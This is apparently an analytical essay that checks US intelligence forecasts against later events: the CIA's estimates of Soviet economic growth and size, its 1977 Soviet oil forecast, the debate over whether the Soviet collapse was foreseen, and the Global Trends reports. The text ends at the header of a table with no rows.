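| 1976–80 | | 3.0 (to 1979) | 1.9 | 4.4 (to 1979) |
| 1981–85 | | | 1.8 | |

Moynihan was right that the CIA had portrayed the Soviet economy as growing faster than the American one. The agency's 1982 figures show faster Soviet growth in every five-year period until 1975, but slower growth than America's in the late 1970s. No version of the figures shows the Soviet economy soaring in the years when Moynihan said the agencies were reporting that it was.

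Most of the revisions were downward. The 1967 figures imply that Soviet output grew by 89% in the 1950s, and the 1990 figures imply 66%. Some of the difference may come from the choice of prices. Goods that become cheaper usually become more plentiful too, so growth looks faster in old prices than in new ones. In *A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective*, Dikhanov (1999) notes that American machinery output rose more than fifteenfold between 1899 and 1939 in 1899 prices but only doubled in 1939 prices. The CIA's 1990 series used Soviet prices of 1982, and Noren says that earlier prices would have given marginally higher growth. A reviewer who treats the newest series as the truth will therefore count some of this price effect as error in the older ones.

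The CIA's long-range forecasts of Soviet growth were close to the agency's own later estimates. In December 1954 its analysts projected growth of 4.2% or 5.2% a year from 1953 to 1975, depending on how much the Soviets invested. A 1982 CIA study put actual growth at 5.1%, and the agency's 1990 figures imply roughly 4.6%. But growth slowed sharply during the period, which the 1954 analysts did not project. They had assumed from past trends that productivity would rise slightly.

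Later forecasts were too high at first. In 1977 the CIA's best case for 1981 to 1985 was growth of 3 to 3.5% a year, though its analysts thought there was a good chance that growth would be lower. In 1979 their baseline was 2.5%, and by 1982 it was under 2% for the decade. The 1990 series gives 1.8%. As with the missile forecasts, the revisions were all in the same direction, but the analysts corrected these growth forecasts within five years. They were also less optimistic than most outsiders. According to Trachtenberg, when the CIA forecast growth of only 2%, one observer reported that most analysts were "highly skeptical that the slowdown will go that far".

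Checking the CIA's forecasts against its own estimates tests consistency more than accuracy, a weakness Abbot Smith noticed in 1958. Outside judgments help somewhat. *Measuring the Performance of a Communist Command Economy* (1998), by Angus Maddison, found considerable merit in the CIA's work, particularly on growth rates. Maddison was a leading authority on national accounts and had no stake in the agency's reputation. Charles Wolf, however, thought the CIA had persistently overstated growth by at least a couple of percentage points. Economists still study the question, and Voskoboynikov's *Accounting for growth in the USSR and Russia, 1950–2012* (2021) covers the whole postwar Soviet period.

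### The forecast that the Soviets would catch up

In the late 1950s the CIA expected the Soviet Union to close much of its economic gap with the United States. Allen Dulles, then the agency's director, told a congressional committee in 1959 that Soviet industry was forecast to keep growing by 8 or 9% a year. He said the gap would then be "dangerously narrowed" by 1970 unless American industry grew faster. In June 1960 the CIA forecast that Soviet output would grow by 80% in ten years, or about 6% a year. John F. Kennedy made the Soviet challenge a theme of that year's presidential campaign.

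Soviet output grew by 61 to 64% in the 1960s, according to the CIA's later series, less than the 80% forecast. That error explains only about half of why the Soviets failed to catch up, because American growth also sped up. It had averaged 2.8% a year in President Eisenhower's second term. If it had stayed at that rate while Soviet output grew by 80%, Soviet output would have risen from 48% of American output to about 66% in ten years. American output instead grew by about 46% over the decade, so with actual Soviet growth the figure would have reached only about 53%. In 1970 the CIA estimated that it had risen from 48% in 1961 to 51% in 1969. At that pace the Soviets would have drawn level around 2058.

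Dulles's warning was not strictly wrong, because he had made it conditional on American growth. It may even have helped prevent the outcome it described. Kennedy had campaigned on the danger of falling behind, and Trachtenberg partly credits his modest expansionary policies for the American revival.

The forecasters had assumed that the Soviet economy would keep growing as it had during a good decade. By the early 1960s, the Soviets had already plowed up new farmland and copied the foreign technology that was easiest to copy. In January 1964, the CIA reported that growth had fallen below 2.5% in 1962 and 1963. Rush Greenslade, the agency's leading expert on the Soviet economy, wrote that "the suddenness of the change, like a horse going lame, surprised many". Bad harvests had caused much of the drop, and growth partly recovered.

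CIA analysts first blamed the longer slowdown on defense spending, which Moscow could cut. By 1970 they had rejected this explanation, because defense had taken a larger share of output in the 1950s, when the economy grew quickly. They and academic economists such as Abram Bergson of Harvard now thought growth had slowed because it had come mainly from adding workers and machines, and the Soviets could not keep adding them fast enough.

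In Noren's illustration of the CIA's method, 1% more labor raises output by 0.75%, and 1% more capital raises it by 0.25%. If the labor force grows by 1% a year and productivity does not improve, the capital stock must grow by 13% a year for output to grow by 4%. Investment would then take an ever larger share of output, leaving less for other uses. The Soviet Union could avoid this by using labor and capital more productively, but its productivity gains were shrinking. In figures that Trachtenberg cites, the CIA estimated that the combined productivity of labor and capital grew by 2.8% a year in the late 1950s and 0.6% a year in the early 1960s, and by 1977 it had concluded that productivity had fallen in the early 1970s.

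The CIA attributed the Soviet slowdown to poor productivity. Trachtenberg considers this diagnosis more important than any of the numbers, and it is the best part of the agency's economic record. A forecaster who blamed bad weather or defense spending in 1965 would have expected a recovery, while one who blamed productivity would have expected growth to keep falling, as it did from the late 1960s on.

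### How large the economy was

In 1984 the CIA estimated that Soviet GNP had been 49% of American GNP in 1960, 58% in 1975 and 55% in 1983. The table compares its figures with other estimates. The last column shows how much too high the CIA's figure was if the other estimate is right.

| Other estimate | Year | Soviet share of US output | CIA's figure | CIA too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet statistical office, as converted by Dikhanov | 1987 | 45.5% | 53% | 16% |
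| Maddison's later series | About 1975 | 45% | 58% | 29% |
| International price comparison | 1990 | About 36% | 49% | 35% |
| Wolf | Not given | At most 30% | About 50% | At least 67% |
| Moynihan | About 1990 | About 17% | About 50% | 200% |

The first three estimates are the best supported. Dikhanov converted an official Soviet comparison, made in American prices, to something like the CIA's geometric mean. Oddly, the Soviet government's own figure is lower than the CIA's. The international comparison, the first in which the Soviet Union took part, put Soviet output per head at 31.6% of the American level, and the Soviet population was about 15% larger. Maddison's figures come from a 2009 database, so they reflect a later view than the 1998 article.

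These estimates suggest that the CIA overstated the size of the Soviet economy by between a sixth and a third. Noren comes close to conceding this, writing that realistic adjustments for quality would not take a ratio of 50% below 40%. Even the international comparison implies an error far smaller than Moynihan's factor of three. Trachtenberg also concludes that the CIA's estimates were probably too high but nowhere near as wrong as Moynihan said. He points out that a very poor country could not have built the Soviet armed forces. This argument rebuts the joke that the Soviet Union was "Upper Volta with nuclear weapons", but it is weaker against an estimate like Wolf's, since a smaller economy could have supported the same forces by spending a larger share of its output on them.

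Wolf's claims about size and growth also fit together in a way that Moynihan's don't. If the Soviet share was 30% in 1983, and the CIA had overstated Soviet growth by two points a year since 1960, then the share in 1960 was about 42%. The CIA would have been roughly right about the size of the economy in 1960 but missed a long relative decline. If Moynihan was right that the CIA had hugely overstated both size and growth for forty years, the error in size should have been much smaller at the start than at the end. Moynihan offered no data series that showed this.

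James Millar's panel of outside economists, which reported to the House intelligence committee in November 1991, thought the CIA had invited misunderstanding by giving the comparison as one averaged ratio. But the panel found most of the reports on Soviet GNP through 1988 "accurate, illuminating, and timely", and could hardly believe that anyone had read them as describing a boom (quoted in MacEachin, *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*). The panel's report was later published as *An Evaluation of the CIA's Analysis of Soviet Economic Performance, 1970-90* (Berkowitz, Berliner, Gregory et al., 1993).

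In March 1989 the CIA wrote that the Soviet economy had once reached nearly 60% of American GNP. That figure was an average of dollar and ruble estimates that were more than 25 percentage points apart. If the gap was exactly 25 points, the dollar estimate was about 74% and the ruble estimate about 49%. A reader told "between 49 and 74%, and probably less because of poor quality" would have understood much better what was known than one told "60%".

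The panel's favorable verdict deserves slightly less weight because its members were academic specialists, partly judging a consensus they had helped to form. Trachtenberg notes that CIA analysts and academic economists belonged to one intellectual community. Mendelowitz told the Senate in 1990 that the CIA had refused to brief staff from GAO, an outside reviewer, or show them any critiques of its methods. GAO's *Soviet Economy* (1991) nonetheless recommended that the CIA give the comparison as a range and explain its calculation. GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented, because "The Soviet Union no longer exists."

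Abraham Becker, a RAND economist, reviewed the dispute at length in *Intelligence Fiasco or Reasoned Accounting?* (1994). MacEachin reads the study as implying that the CIA's presentation was a bigger problem than its methods. At a later conference, Becker added that the public had confused GNP with welfare and that the CIA's abrupt revisions of its defense figures had damaged the agency's credibility.

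### What visitors saw

Many critics relied more on their own observations than on rival calculations. Herbert Meyer, an assistant to the CIA's director in the early 1980s, had visited the Soviet Union and said that what he saw did not look like an economy growing by 3% a year, though the CIA's figure was slightly under 2%. The economist Anders Åslund argued that if the CIA's assessments were right, Mikhail Gorbachev's urgency about reform would make no sense.

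The CIA's estimates of the Soviet economy were less favorable than these critics supposed. For 1976, its analysts put total Soviet output at 60% of the American level, but consumption per head at only 37%, which they later cut to 34%. They put spending on defense and space at 136% of the American level. The CIA agreed that the shops and apartments a visitor to Moscow saw were about a third of the American standard, but much of the rest of Soviet output went into weapons, factories and construction. MacEachin makes a similar reply to Meyer and Åslund, that GNP measures gross output whether or not it benefits anyone.

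That is a fair answer about the size of the economy, but a weaker one about growth. If a rising share of Soviet output consisted of shoes that nobody would wear and buildings that nobody finished, then useful output was growing more slowly than GNP, and may not have been growing at all. The critics could not measure the difference from their impressions, but they did identify a problem that the CIA's method, which relied on physical quantities, was bad at detecting.

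Émigré economists had made such arguments for years, and some put Soviet output far below the CIA's estimates. One of them, Igor Birman, also claimed that Westerners had begun to talk about Soviet economic problems only in 1981 or 1982. That is wrong, since Greenslade had called the slowdown "now a well-known story" in 1966. But Becker thought that American specialists had been wrong to neglect the émigrés, and he blamed this on mistrust between the two groups. In 1990 a group of Soviet economists visited the United States, and the Deseret News wrote that the CIA had been caught "with its statistics down".

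Trachtenberg replies that the existence of lower estimates doesn't show that the CIA was wrong, especially since other economists have criticized the methods behind them. Russian experts also disagreed. V. M. Kudrov, a leading Soviet specialist on the American economy, thought the CIA had done a good job. Economists who had lived under the Soviet system knew more about the quality of its goods than CIA analysts did, but they still needed data on prices and quantities to compare the Soviet economy with that of the United States.

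### The oil forecast of 1977

The CIA made one economic forecast that reviewers can check year by year without choosing any prices. In March 1977 its analysts wrote that Soviet oil output would peak at 550 to 600 million metric tons a year, perhaps as soon as 1978 and "certainly" by the early 1980s. They expected output to fall sharply after that and said the Soviet Union might have to start importing oil. They reasoned that the country was using up its reserves faster than it was finding new ones, and that water was seeping into the existing wells. Noren reports how the forecast turned out.

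| Year | Soviet oil output (million metric tons) | How the forecast looked |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 603 | Slightly above the highest expected peak |
| 1983 | 616 | Still no decline |
| 1985 | 595 | Down 3% in two years |
| 1987 and 1988 | 624 | A new high |

The upper end of the forecast for the peak was only 4% too low, but the analysts were wrong about the decline, the part of the forecast that people cared about. The Soviet Union remained an exporter. A reviewer in 1985 might have concluded that the predicted fall had begun a little late, but by 1988 that conclusion would have looked clearly wrong.

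Noren defends the analysts by saying they correctly identified the problems that eventually brought production down. That deserves only partial credit, because every oil region declines eventually, and the 1977 paper had given dates for the decline. The analysts had underestimated Soviet reserves, using open Soviet publications that did not usually understate the country's potential. They had also underestimated Moscow's ability to change its plans, and did not expect it to shift resources to Siberian oil in the middle of a five-year plan. The missile forecasts, by contrast, had often overestimated the Soviets' ability to carry out plans on time.

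Nine months earlier, in June 1976, the CIA had published a less dramatic forecast that the Soviets would produce 590 million tons of oil in 1980, below the Soviet plan of 620 to 640 million. They produced 603 million, so the forecast was about 2% too low. The forecast that replaced it was less accurate, though the agency's reasons for worrying about the oil fields were sound.

The oil forecast also affected the CIA's view of the whole economy. In their July 1977 paper, analysts gave a "looming oil shortage" as one reason to expect slower growth. Oil output held up better than they expected, while the economy grew even more slowly than in their best case. A reviewer who looked only at the growth forecast would have found them right to be pessimistic and might have missed that one of their main reasons was wrong. In 1984, when they were more hopeful about energy, they raised the growth forecast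 only marginally.

### Why there is no final figure

Estimates of the size of the Soviet economy depend on the prices used to value its output, so they can't be checked the way a figure for tons of oil can. This is also true of the later estimates that make the CIA's look too high. The 1990 international comparison linked the Soviet Union to the United States through Austria. The ratio of Soviet to Austrian output was about 38% lower when valued in rubles than in Austrian schillings, and the final figure had to be a compromise between the two, much as the CIA's had been.

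Dikhanov linked the Soviet Union to the United States through a 1985 comparison with Hungary and found that Soviet output per head was 38% of the American level. Carried forward to 1990, this becomes 35%, compared with 31.6% in the direct 1990 comparison. Part of the gap arose because statisticians adjusted for low productivity in services in 1990 but not in 1985. Another part arose because estimates of Austria's change relative to the United States over those five years differed by 12% between national growth rates and the international comparisons, even though both countries had market prices and good statistics.

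Trachtenberg says only that the most reasonable calculations today give lower figures than the CIA's, not that anyone has found the correct figure. Soviet archives could still improve the count of cars, for example, or show how many broke down, but they cannot show what buyers would have paid for a car if they had been free to choose, because the state set the prices and rationed the cars.

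## Whether the Soviet collapse was foreseen

The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of December 1991. The following May, the Washington Times quoted Senator Moynihan as saying that the CIA had failed in its "single, overriding defining mission" of tracking what was happening in the Soviet Union. Three years later, Bruce Berkowitz and Jeffrey Richelson wrote in *The CIA Vindicated*, an essay in The National Interest, that the intelligence agencies "did not fail to predict the Soviet collapse".

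Those who say the collapse was foreseen and those who say it was missed can both cite real documents, partly because they mean different things by "the collapse". Analysts could have foreseen that the economy was failing, that the political system could not last, that Mikhail Gorbachev would lose power, or that the union would break up by about 1991. Each of these could have happened without the next. Berkowitz (2008), in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse*, notes that a more ruthless leader might have kept the state going for another ten or fifteen years, as in North Korea, and that a more flexible one might have saved the party, as in China.

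### The economy and the system

The CIA warned about the Soviet economy early and clearly. In June 1979 its director, Stansfield Turner, told a congressional committee that a continued decline in growth was "inevitable through most of the 1980s". The next year he said that by mid-decade the outlook might be so dismal that the Soviet leadership would turn to more liberal policies, perhaps including structural reforms. Gorbachev took power in 1985 and eventually adopted such policies.

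A correct forecast of economic trouble is weak evidence that anyone foresaw the collapse. In *US Intelligence on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, 1989-1991* (1999), a CIA document collection, Fischer quotes a former Soviet economist who points out that many countries have poor economies, but political systems rarely collapse in peacetime. Fischer adds that most experts think Gorbachev's reforms wrecked the economy, which had been stagnant but not in crisis.

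CIA analysts were less definite about whether the system could last. In excerpts that MacEachin collected, they wrote in August 1979 that consumer discontent would probably not threaten the state in the short run but "could have severe political consequences" later. In December 1982 they thought that police powers and the population's respect for authority would let the regime contain open dissent. In April 1986 they expected no fundamental challenge to its control in the rest of the 1980s, but wrote that the longer-run consequences might be "incalculable at present".

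The agencies were just as reassuring in their joint estimate of November 1985. They wrote that over the next five years, "and for the foreseeable future", the country's troubles would "not present a challenge to the system of political control". In November 1990, five years later, they wrote in a new NIE that the old communist order was "in its death throes".

The CIA became pessimistic sooner than the other agencies. In April 1989 its analysts called the Soviet Union less stable "than at any time since Stalin's great purge". In November, however, the agencies jointly wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) that the turmoil of the next two years would most likely "be manageable" without repression severe enough to derail reform. John Helgerson, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, dissented and saw "a significant chance" that Gorbachev would "progressively lose control of events".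 Within those two years, hard-liners attempted a coup and the Communist Party lost power. The dissent was much more accurate than the main text, so a review of the CIA's judgments will be more favorable than a review of the NIE.

### Gorbachev and the union

CIA analysts at first thought Gorbachev's position was secure. In February 1987 they wrote that avoiding hard choices "probably would not cost him his job". By July they thought that if the party suspected it was losing control, it "could well execute an abrupt about-face, discarding Gorbachev along the way". On September 27, 1988, the CIA's Soviet office saw a good chance that members of the Politburo would move against him or that he would strike first. He struck first three days later. The forecast was impressive short-range analysis, though it would also have come true if he had lost.

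In September 1989 the analysts called Gorbachev's longer-term chances of overcoming his problems "doubtful at best". In April 1991 they wrote that military and security chiefs were preparing for a broad use of force, and that such an attempt might fail even in the short run. A coup was attempted that August and failed. Gorbachev returned to office but lost it in December, when the republics dissolved the union. A reviewer has to decide whether the warning about a coup counts as a forecast of the dissolution.

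The agencies had the most trouble predicting the breakup itself. In April 1989 CIA analysts wrote that nationalist movements, "if unchecked, could threaten to tear the system apart". In the November 1990 NIE, the agencies wrote that "the Soviet Union as we have known it is finished", but thought a loose federation might replace it. In May 1991 CIA analysts forecast that within a year power would shift heavily to the republics unless a coup prevented it, which was close to what happened. In July the agencies described four possible futures for the next five years. They thought the most likely were a looser, voluntary union under Gorbachev and a "chaotic and violent" breakup into many states.

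In September 1991, after the failed coup, the agencies ranked three outcomes for the coming year. They thought "disintegration" the least likely, but by this they meant something worse than a breakup, with authoritarian governments in some republics and fights over nuclear weapons. In the outcome they thought most likely, several important republics would leave but keep a common market, while Russia and others tried to coordinate their foreign and military policies. The union dissolved in December, and the Commonwealth of Independent States, which replaced it, somewhat resembled this outcome. Fischer calls the estimate both right and wrong.

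### The case for the agencies

MacEachin ran the CIA's Soviet office from 1984 to March 1989 and later headed all of the agency's analysis, so in his 1996 monograph he was partly defending his own work. He set out to refute the charge that the CIA had been blatantly wrong. The excerpts from 36 documents in his appendix refute the claim that the agency never noticed the Soviet decline, but he concedes that it did not forecast the breakup "either in timing or form" with the sense of inevitability its critics now assume.

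MacEachin argues that nobody could have foreseen the Soviet collapse. Konstantin Chernenko, Gorbachev's predecessor, might have lived longer. Shortly before Chernenko died, the American embassy reported speculation that Viktor Grishin, the Moscow party chief, was the leading contender to succeed him. MacEachin doubts that the Soviet Union would have broken up in 1991 under Grishin. This is a good argument against demanding a confident forecast in 1985, when a low probability may have been reasonable. But analysts could still have given odds, and in the 1985 NIE they wrote only that they did "not exclude the possibility" of a serious threat to the regime "at some unforeseeable future time", which no outcome could contradict. MacEachin's summary, that conditions made it inevitable "that something would happen", has the same weakness.

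Berkowitz and Richelson distinguish between detecting decline, forecasting a political crisis, and warning that a crisis is about to break. Berkowitz later gave these tasks time frames of about five to ten years, one to five years, and a year or less, and judged the agencies' overall performance "generally good and sometimes outstanding". That judgment is fair for the economic decline and for much of 1991, but too favorable for the years in between, which include the optimistic NIE of November 1989.

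Berkowitz and Richelson's defense of the 1985 NIE is also weak. They point out that its five-year forecast of stability ended just before the collapse. But the agencies also predicted stability "for the foreseeable future" and expected the regime to be grappling with its problems "well beyond" the 1980s. Berkowitz's later article misattributes a warning of a possible coup or assassination to "the 1989 NIE", though his own note shows that it comes from the CIA paper of April 1989. The error makes the agencies as a group look more pessimistic about the regime than they were.

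### The case against them

The most quoted critic was Turner, who had left the CIA in 1981. In a 1991 article he conceded that some analysts might have been prescient but said that "the corporate view missed by a mile". Senator Moynihan repeated the passage for more than a decade, and Berkowitz could not find any occasion when Moynihan had quoted an intelligence paper.

Part of Turner's complaint is wrong. He wrote that he had never heard the CIA suggest that many Soviets recognized a systemic economic problem, but the record of his 1979 testimony cites a high-level Soviet commission on economic growth as a sign of the government's concern. Turner had a better case on the political collapse. The NIEs were the agencies' corporate view, and in both 1985 and 1989 the agencies used them to tell the president that the Soviet system would probably hold.

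The military estimates also support the critics. In a February 1989 forecast through the 1990s, the agencies wrote that the forces of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would "remain the largest aggregation of military power in the world". Fourteen months later they called the alliance "essentially dead". Defenders of the record quote mainly from papers on Soviet politics and economics, where analysts expressed doubts, and much less from papers in which analysts assumed the Soviet state would survive.

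MacEachin gave the critics some of their best evidence. In late 1988, after Gorbachev surprised Washington by announcing large troop cuts, MacEachin told Congress that the CIA had "never really looked at the Soviet Union as a political entity" in which pressure for transformation was building. He added that if such a study had existed, he would not have published it, because "people would have been calling for my head". His claim that the CIA had never really looked was exaggerated, since his office had written at length in 1986 about social and political strain. But if analysts held back their more radical thoughts for fear of ridicule, the agency deserves some blame for not reporting them.

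### Choosing from a large archive

MacEachin answers the charge of selective quotation by pointing to the volume of material, much of which the CIA had published from the start, but volume offers little protection against selective quotation. If analysts wrote 300 papers with ten judgments each, and one judgment in fifty warned of serious instability, a defender could fill an appendix with 60 warnings and a critic could fill a far longer one with reassurances. Every quotation would be accurate, but neither appendix would show what the papers as a whole conveyed.

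MacEachin quotes the agencies' statement in the 1985 NIE that they did not exclude a future threat to the regime, but omits their statement that there would be no such challenge for at least five years. Berkowitz and Richelson quote the second statement, and MacEachin includes similar reassurances from other papers, so neither defense leaves out all the unfavorable evidence.

The CIA also had a lot of influence over which documents people could read. It funded Kirsten Lundberg's Harvard case study, where Richelson, an outside scholar at the National Security Archive, found references to many of the papers he then requested under the Freedom of Information Act. Fischer, who chose the documents for the 1999 collection, worked on the agency's history staff, and his volume omits the 1985 NIE because it covers only the Bush administration. Berkowitz had begun his career at the CIA, and the agency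 later reprinted his article in *Ronald Reagan and the End of the Cold War* (2011), a symposium booklet. None of this makes the quotations false, but it is a reason to want a list of documents that were not picked to show whether the collapse was foreseen.

The declassified record had its widest gap on the Soviet nationalities, whose unrest helped to break up the union. MacEachin says the CIA published several papers on them, but most were still secret in 1996.

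### What a fair test would fix in advance

A reviewer should begin with a complete list, such as every NIE on Soviet internal affairs and every paper from the CIA's Soviet office between 1977 and August 1991. The reviewer should score dissents separately and, if some papers are still secret, report how many.

The reviewer has to give each claim a definite outcome and a date. For example, the reviewer might read "The system could not last" as a forecast that the Communist Party would lose its monopoly of power by the end of 1991. The reviewer also has to decide how far off a forecast can be and still count as correct. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in the title of a 1970 book whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. The country lasted seven years past that date, and whether Amalrik deserves credit depends on a margin of error that nobody set beforehand.

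The hardest choice is what to count as a warning. For each claim, the table gives the strongest warning in the documents that MacEachin, Fischer, and Berkowitz and Richelson quote. Defenders of the agencies chose most of these documents, so the table probably makes the agencies' record look better than it was.

| Claim | Five years before the end (by December 1986) | One year before the end (by December 1990) |
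|---|---|---|
| The economy was failing | Stated outright | Stated outright |
| The system could not last | Possible at some unknown time | Stated outright |
| Gorbachev would lose power | Possible if his program failed | Doubtful that he could overcome his problems |
| The union would break up | Ethnic discontent, but no forecast of a breakup | Possible, with no date |

The agencies' warnings were adequate on all four claims if a warning only has to raise the possibility of an event a year ahead, but only on the economy if it has to call the event likely five years ahead. Much of the dispute between Moynihan and the CIA's defenders is about which standard to use, and hindsight bias makes it tempting to choose one after seeing the result.

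A fair test would also count false alarms, because an analyst who predicts trouble every year will eventually be right. In November 1991 the agencies feared the worst civil disorder since the Bolsheviks consolidated power, but it did not occur. In March 1988 they had written that the communist government in Afghanistan would not survive the Soviet withdrawal, but it lasted until 1992. The agencies admitted that error on the first page of their next estimate on the war, which Fischer calls unusual.

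### Warnings that officials did not remember

Berkowitz and Richelson interviewed officials who had received the intelligence. They report that Brent Scowcroft, the national security advisor, did not recall any warning precise enough to act on, and thought that if there had been one, it was "lost in the fog" of daily information. Some other officials never knew that the CIA was gloomier than the other agencies. But Robert Gates, Scowcroft's deputy, said that the CIA's warnings had led the White House to set up a secret group in September 1989 to plan for Gorbachev's fall, and that he had passed the warnings on to President Bush in a memo the following summer.

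Bush and Gates even disagreed about whether a CIA briefing they had read together was a warning. Gates handed Bush the briefing, which described the growing danger that hard-liners would act, on August 17, 1991, the day before the plotters moved. Gates counted it as a warning, but Bush recalled that they had "no specific information on what might happen or when". The plotters had told so few of their own units that intelligence agencies had little to detect.

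A reviewer should score what analysts wrote separately from what officials took in, because a forecast can be accurate even if nobody reads or remembers it. But analysts are responsible for their wording, and a warning made up of "could" and "might" is easy to forget. Abbot Smith's rule of judging a paper by the impression it leaves on a careful reader would identify some of these weak warnings.

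In other cases officials understood the warning and kept supporting Gorbachev anyway. Some told Berkowitz and Richelson that they had wanted as many agreements as possible "before the window closed". The White House staff had asked for the CIA's April 1991 memorandum on the crisis but, according to one account that Fischer cites, dismissed its conclusions as biased toward Boris Yeltsin, Gorbachev's rival.

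## The Global Trends reports checked against events

After the Soviet Union dissolved, US intelligence agencies no longer had one main adversary to forecast. In the fall of 1996, the National Intelligence Council and an institute at the National Defense University held a series of conferences on what the world would be like in 2010. The Council published the results in November 1997 as *Global Trends 2010*. Six more editions followed, about one per presidential term, with the last published in March 2021 and looking ahead to 2040. All are unclassified, and each is named for its target year. The 2015 edition, for example, came out in December 2000.

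The reports' stated horizon grew from 13 years to 19. But Gregory Treverton, who chaired the Council in President Obama's second term, writes in *Global Trends* (2021) that the latest edition and its predecessors looked only five to ten years ahead. He also thinks secret information is of little help beyond a year or so, which is why the Council consulted so many outsiders. In 1997 it relied mainly on experts inside the intelligence agencies. For the 2015 edition it added outside specialists, most of them American, and for the 2020 edition it held six seminars on five continents. By the 2035 edition, according to Treverton, the Council had reached more than 2,000 people and visited more than 30 countries.

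Nobody has shown that consulting a wider circle of experts made the reports more accurate. More experts can catch something the writers missed, but they can also pull a report toward what most experts already believe. Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania, who study forecasting, complained in 2012 that the reports treated "the conventional wisdom of the present as the blueprint for the future".

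The reports also came to rely more on scenarios. In 1997 the Council set out to describe the "most likely consequences" of current trends and deliberately left out alternative scenarios. In 2000 it put four alternative futures in an appendix. By 2008, scenarios written as short fictional accounts of possible futures appeared throughout the main text. In *Reading between the lines of the US intelligence community's latest reports* (2021), Mathew Burrows, who was principal author of three editions, writes that in the mid-1990s the Council thought it could concentrate on trends because American leadership looked assured. A decade later, he writes, it had decided that change was the dominant feature of world politics and that scenarios should be the core of the report.

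### What is left to score

The Council's disclaimers became firmer as its reports included more scenarios. In 2008 it wrote that its report was "not meant to be an exercise in prediction". In 2012 it called predicting the future "an impossible feat". *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015*, an article by Kedar Pavgi of Defense One, compared the 2015 edition with events. David Gordon, a main author of that edition, described it to Pavgi as a set of "explorations".

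But the reports are full of predictions. The National Intelligence Council web page that carried the 2008 disclaimer also stated that the whole international system "will be revolutionized". A press release from ODNI (2008) described the series as analyzing the "likely outcomes" of trends. Abbot Smith's 1958 rule, to read a paper as a reasonably careful customer would and ignore the escape clauses, works well here. A reviewer can fairly score any statement in the Council's own voice that something will, or probably will, be true by the target year. This excludes anything the Council said only "could" or "may" happen. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* also found that many long-range forecasts are too imprecise to judge.

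A more serious objection is that the Council wanted its readers to change the future. Thomas Fingar, its chairman in 2008, told policymakers who disliked where events were heading to "develop and implement policies to change their trajectory". *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow*, a Duck of Minerva reply to Horowitz and Tetlock, argued that accuracy may therefore be "the wrong metric". That would excuse only the forecasts that failed because somebody acted on the problem they described, and a reviewer can usually identify these by looking for the policy that made the difference.

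### The review that the Council commissioned

Before starting on the 2030 edition, the National Intelligence Council commissioned an academic study of the first four Global Trends reports. The Council's *Track Record of Global Trends Works* summarizes the findings. The reviewers thought the reports "correctly foresaw the direction of the vectors: China up, Russia down" but underestimated how fast things would change, above all China's rise. They also wanted more on crises and discontinuities, ideology, how governments and nonstate actors affect each other, and the indirect consequences of events. The reports had taken America's central place in the world for granted, so the reviewers asked for more on how other countries would respond if American power declined or recovered.

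The full study does not appear to be public. In *The World of 2030*, a Washington Examiner review of the 2030 edition, the defense analyst David Adesnik noted that the study was unavailable at the time. Without it, outside readers cannot tell which claims the reviewers checked or how they decided that a direction was right. The summary comes from the organization under review, though it is hardly flattering. When the 2030 edition appeared in December 2012, only the 2010 edition had reached its target year, so the reviewers were judging the other three before their forecast periods had ended, much as the validity studies of the 1950s had done.

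The original texts support the finding that China's economy grew faster than the reports projected. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2015* (2000) reported that many experts thought China could keep growing by 7% a year or more. At exactly 7%, the economy would have been 2.8 times as large after fifteen years. By official Chinese figures, it grew by nearly 10% a year and roughly quadrupled. *Global Trends 2025* (2008) forecast that China would have the world's second-largest economy by 2025 if current trends persisted. China passed Japan to take second place in 2010, less than two years after the report came out.

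The Council may then have overcorrected. In the 2030 edition, it expected China to overtake the United States as the leading economic power before 2030, according to a New York Times summary that Adesnik quotes. In 2025 the Chinese economy was still less than two-thirds the size of the American one at market exchange rates. Adjusted for differences in prices, it was already larger by the mid-2010s. So the forecast looks too fast by one measure and too slow by the other. Reviewers had the same difficulty with the size of the Soviet economy.

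"Russia down" is harder to accept. In 1997 the Council wrote that Russia would remain economically weak "through 2010 and beyond", and that the central government's loss of authority to the regions "will not be easily reversed". Vladimir Putin reversed it within a few years, and the Russian economy grew quickly from 1999 to 2008. Adesnik counts Russia among the vectors that the Council arguably got wrong, but Gordon told Pavgi in late 2014 that Russia was still "a great power in decline". Both positions are defensible because the Council never specified whether it meant Russia's wealth, its armed forces or its influence. The Council did make one good forecast about Russian conduct, writing in 1997 that a nationalist leadership would most likely try to rebuild a sphere of influence over Russia's immediate neighbors. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014.

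By 2008 the Council was making forecasts about Russia that were harder to prove wrong. It wrote that Russia could be "richer, more powerful, and more self-assured in 2025" if it invested in its people and diversified its economy, or could decline significantly if it did not and oil stayed at $50 to $70 a barrel. Almost any outcome would have fallen somewhere between these two.

### Shocks

The reviewers were also right about shocks. In 1997 the Council wrote that sharp breaks with the past "are rare" and that it would focus on evolutionary change. In the scope note to the November 1997 text, it added that its judgments still stood and that the year's trends had "buttressed" them. By then a financial crisis had spread from Thailand to Indonesia and was reaching South Korea. Three years later, the Council acknowledged that *Global Trends 2010* had not predicted the crisis.

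The attacks of September 11, 2001 are the most famous omission. According to The Washington Times (2012), Global Trends 2015, published less than a year before the attacks, mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor the possibility of a terrorist attack on American soil. The second criticism is unfair, because the Council wrote that some terrorists would try to use chemical or biological weapons "against the United States itself", and that those based in the Middle East and Southwest Asia were the most likely to threaten the country. But it expected most terrorist attacks on Americans to take place abroad, and nothing in the report would have led a reader to expect two decades of war.

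Treverton, who was in office in 2015, thought the 2015 edition had done "pretty well" but contained too much straight-line projection. Shortly before September 11, he had finished a book with a cheerful view of globalization. In the last chapter he asked what might upset it, and named a major terrorist attack on the United States and a global recession. Both happened, although a global recession was very likely within fifteen years, and Treverton himself says neither idea was "rocket science".

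### Fourteen claims

The editions for 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025 can now be checked against events. The table lists fourteen of their claims, with the Council's probability words where it used any. "Room for argument" means how easily an honest reviewer could defend the opposite verdict.

| Edition and claim | Probability | Outcome | Verdict | Room for argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
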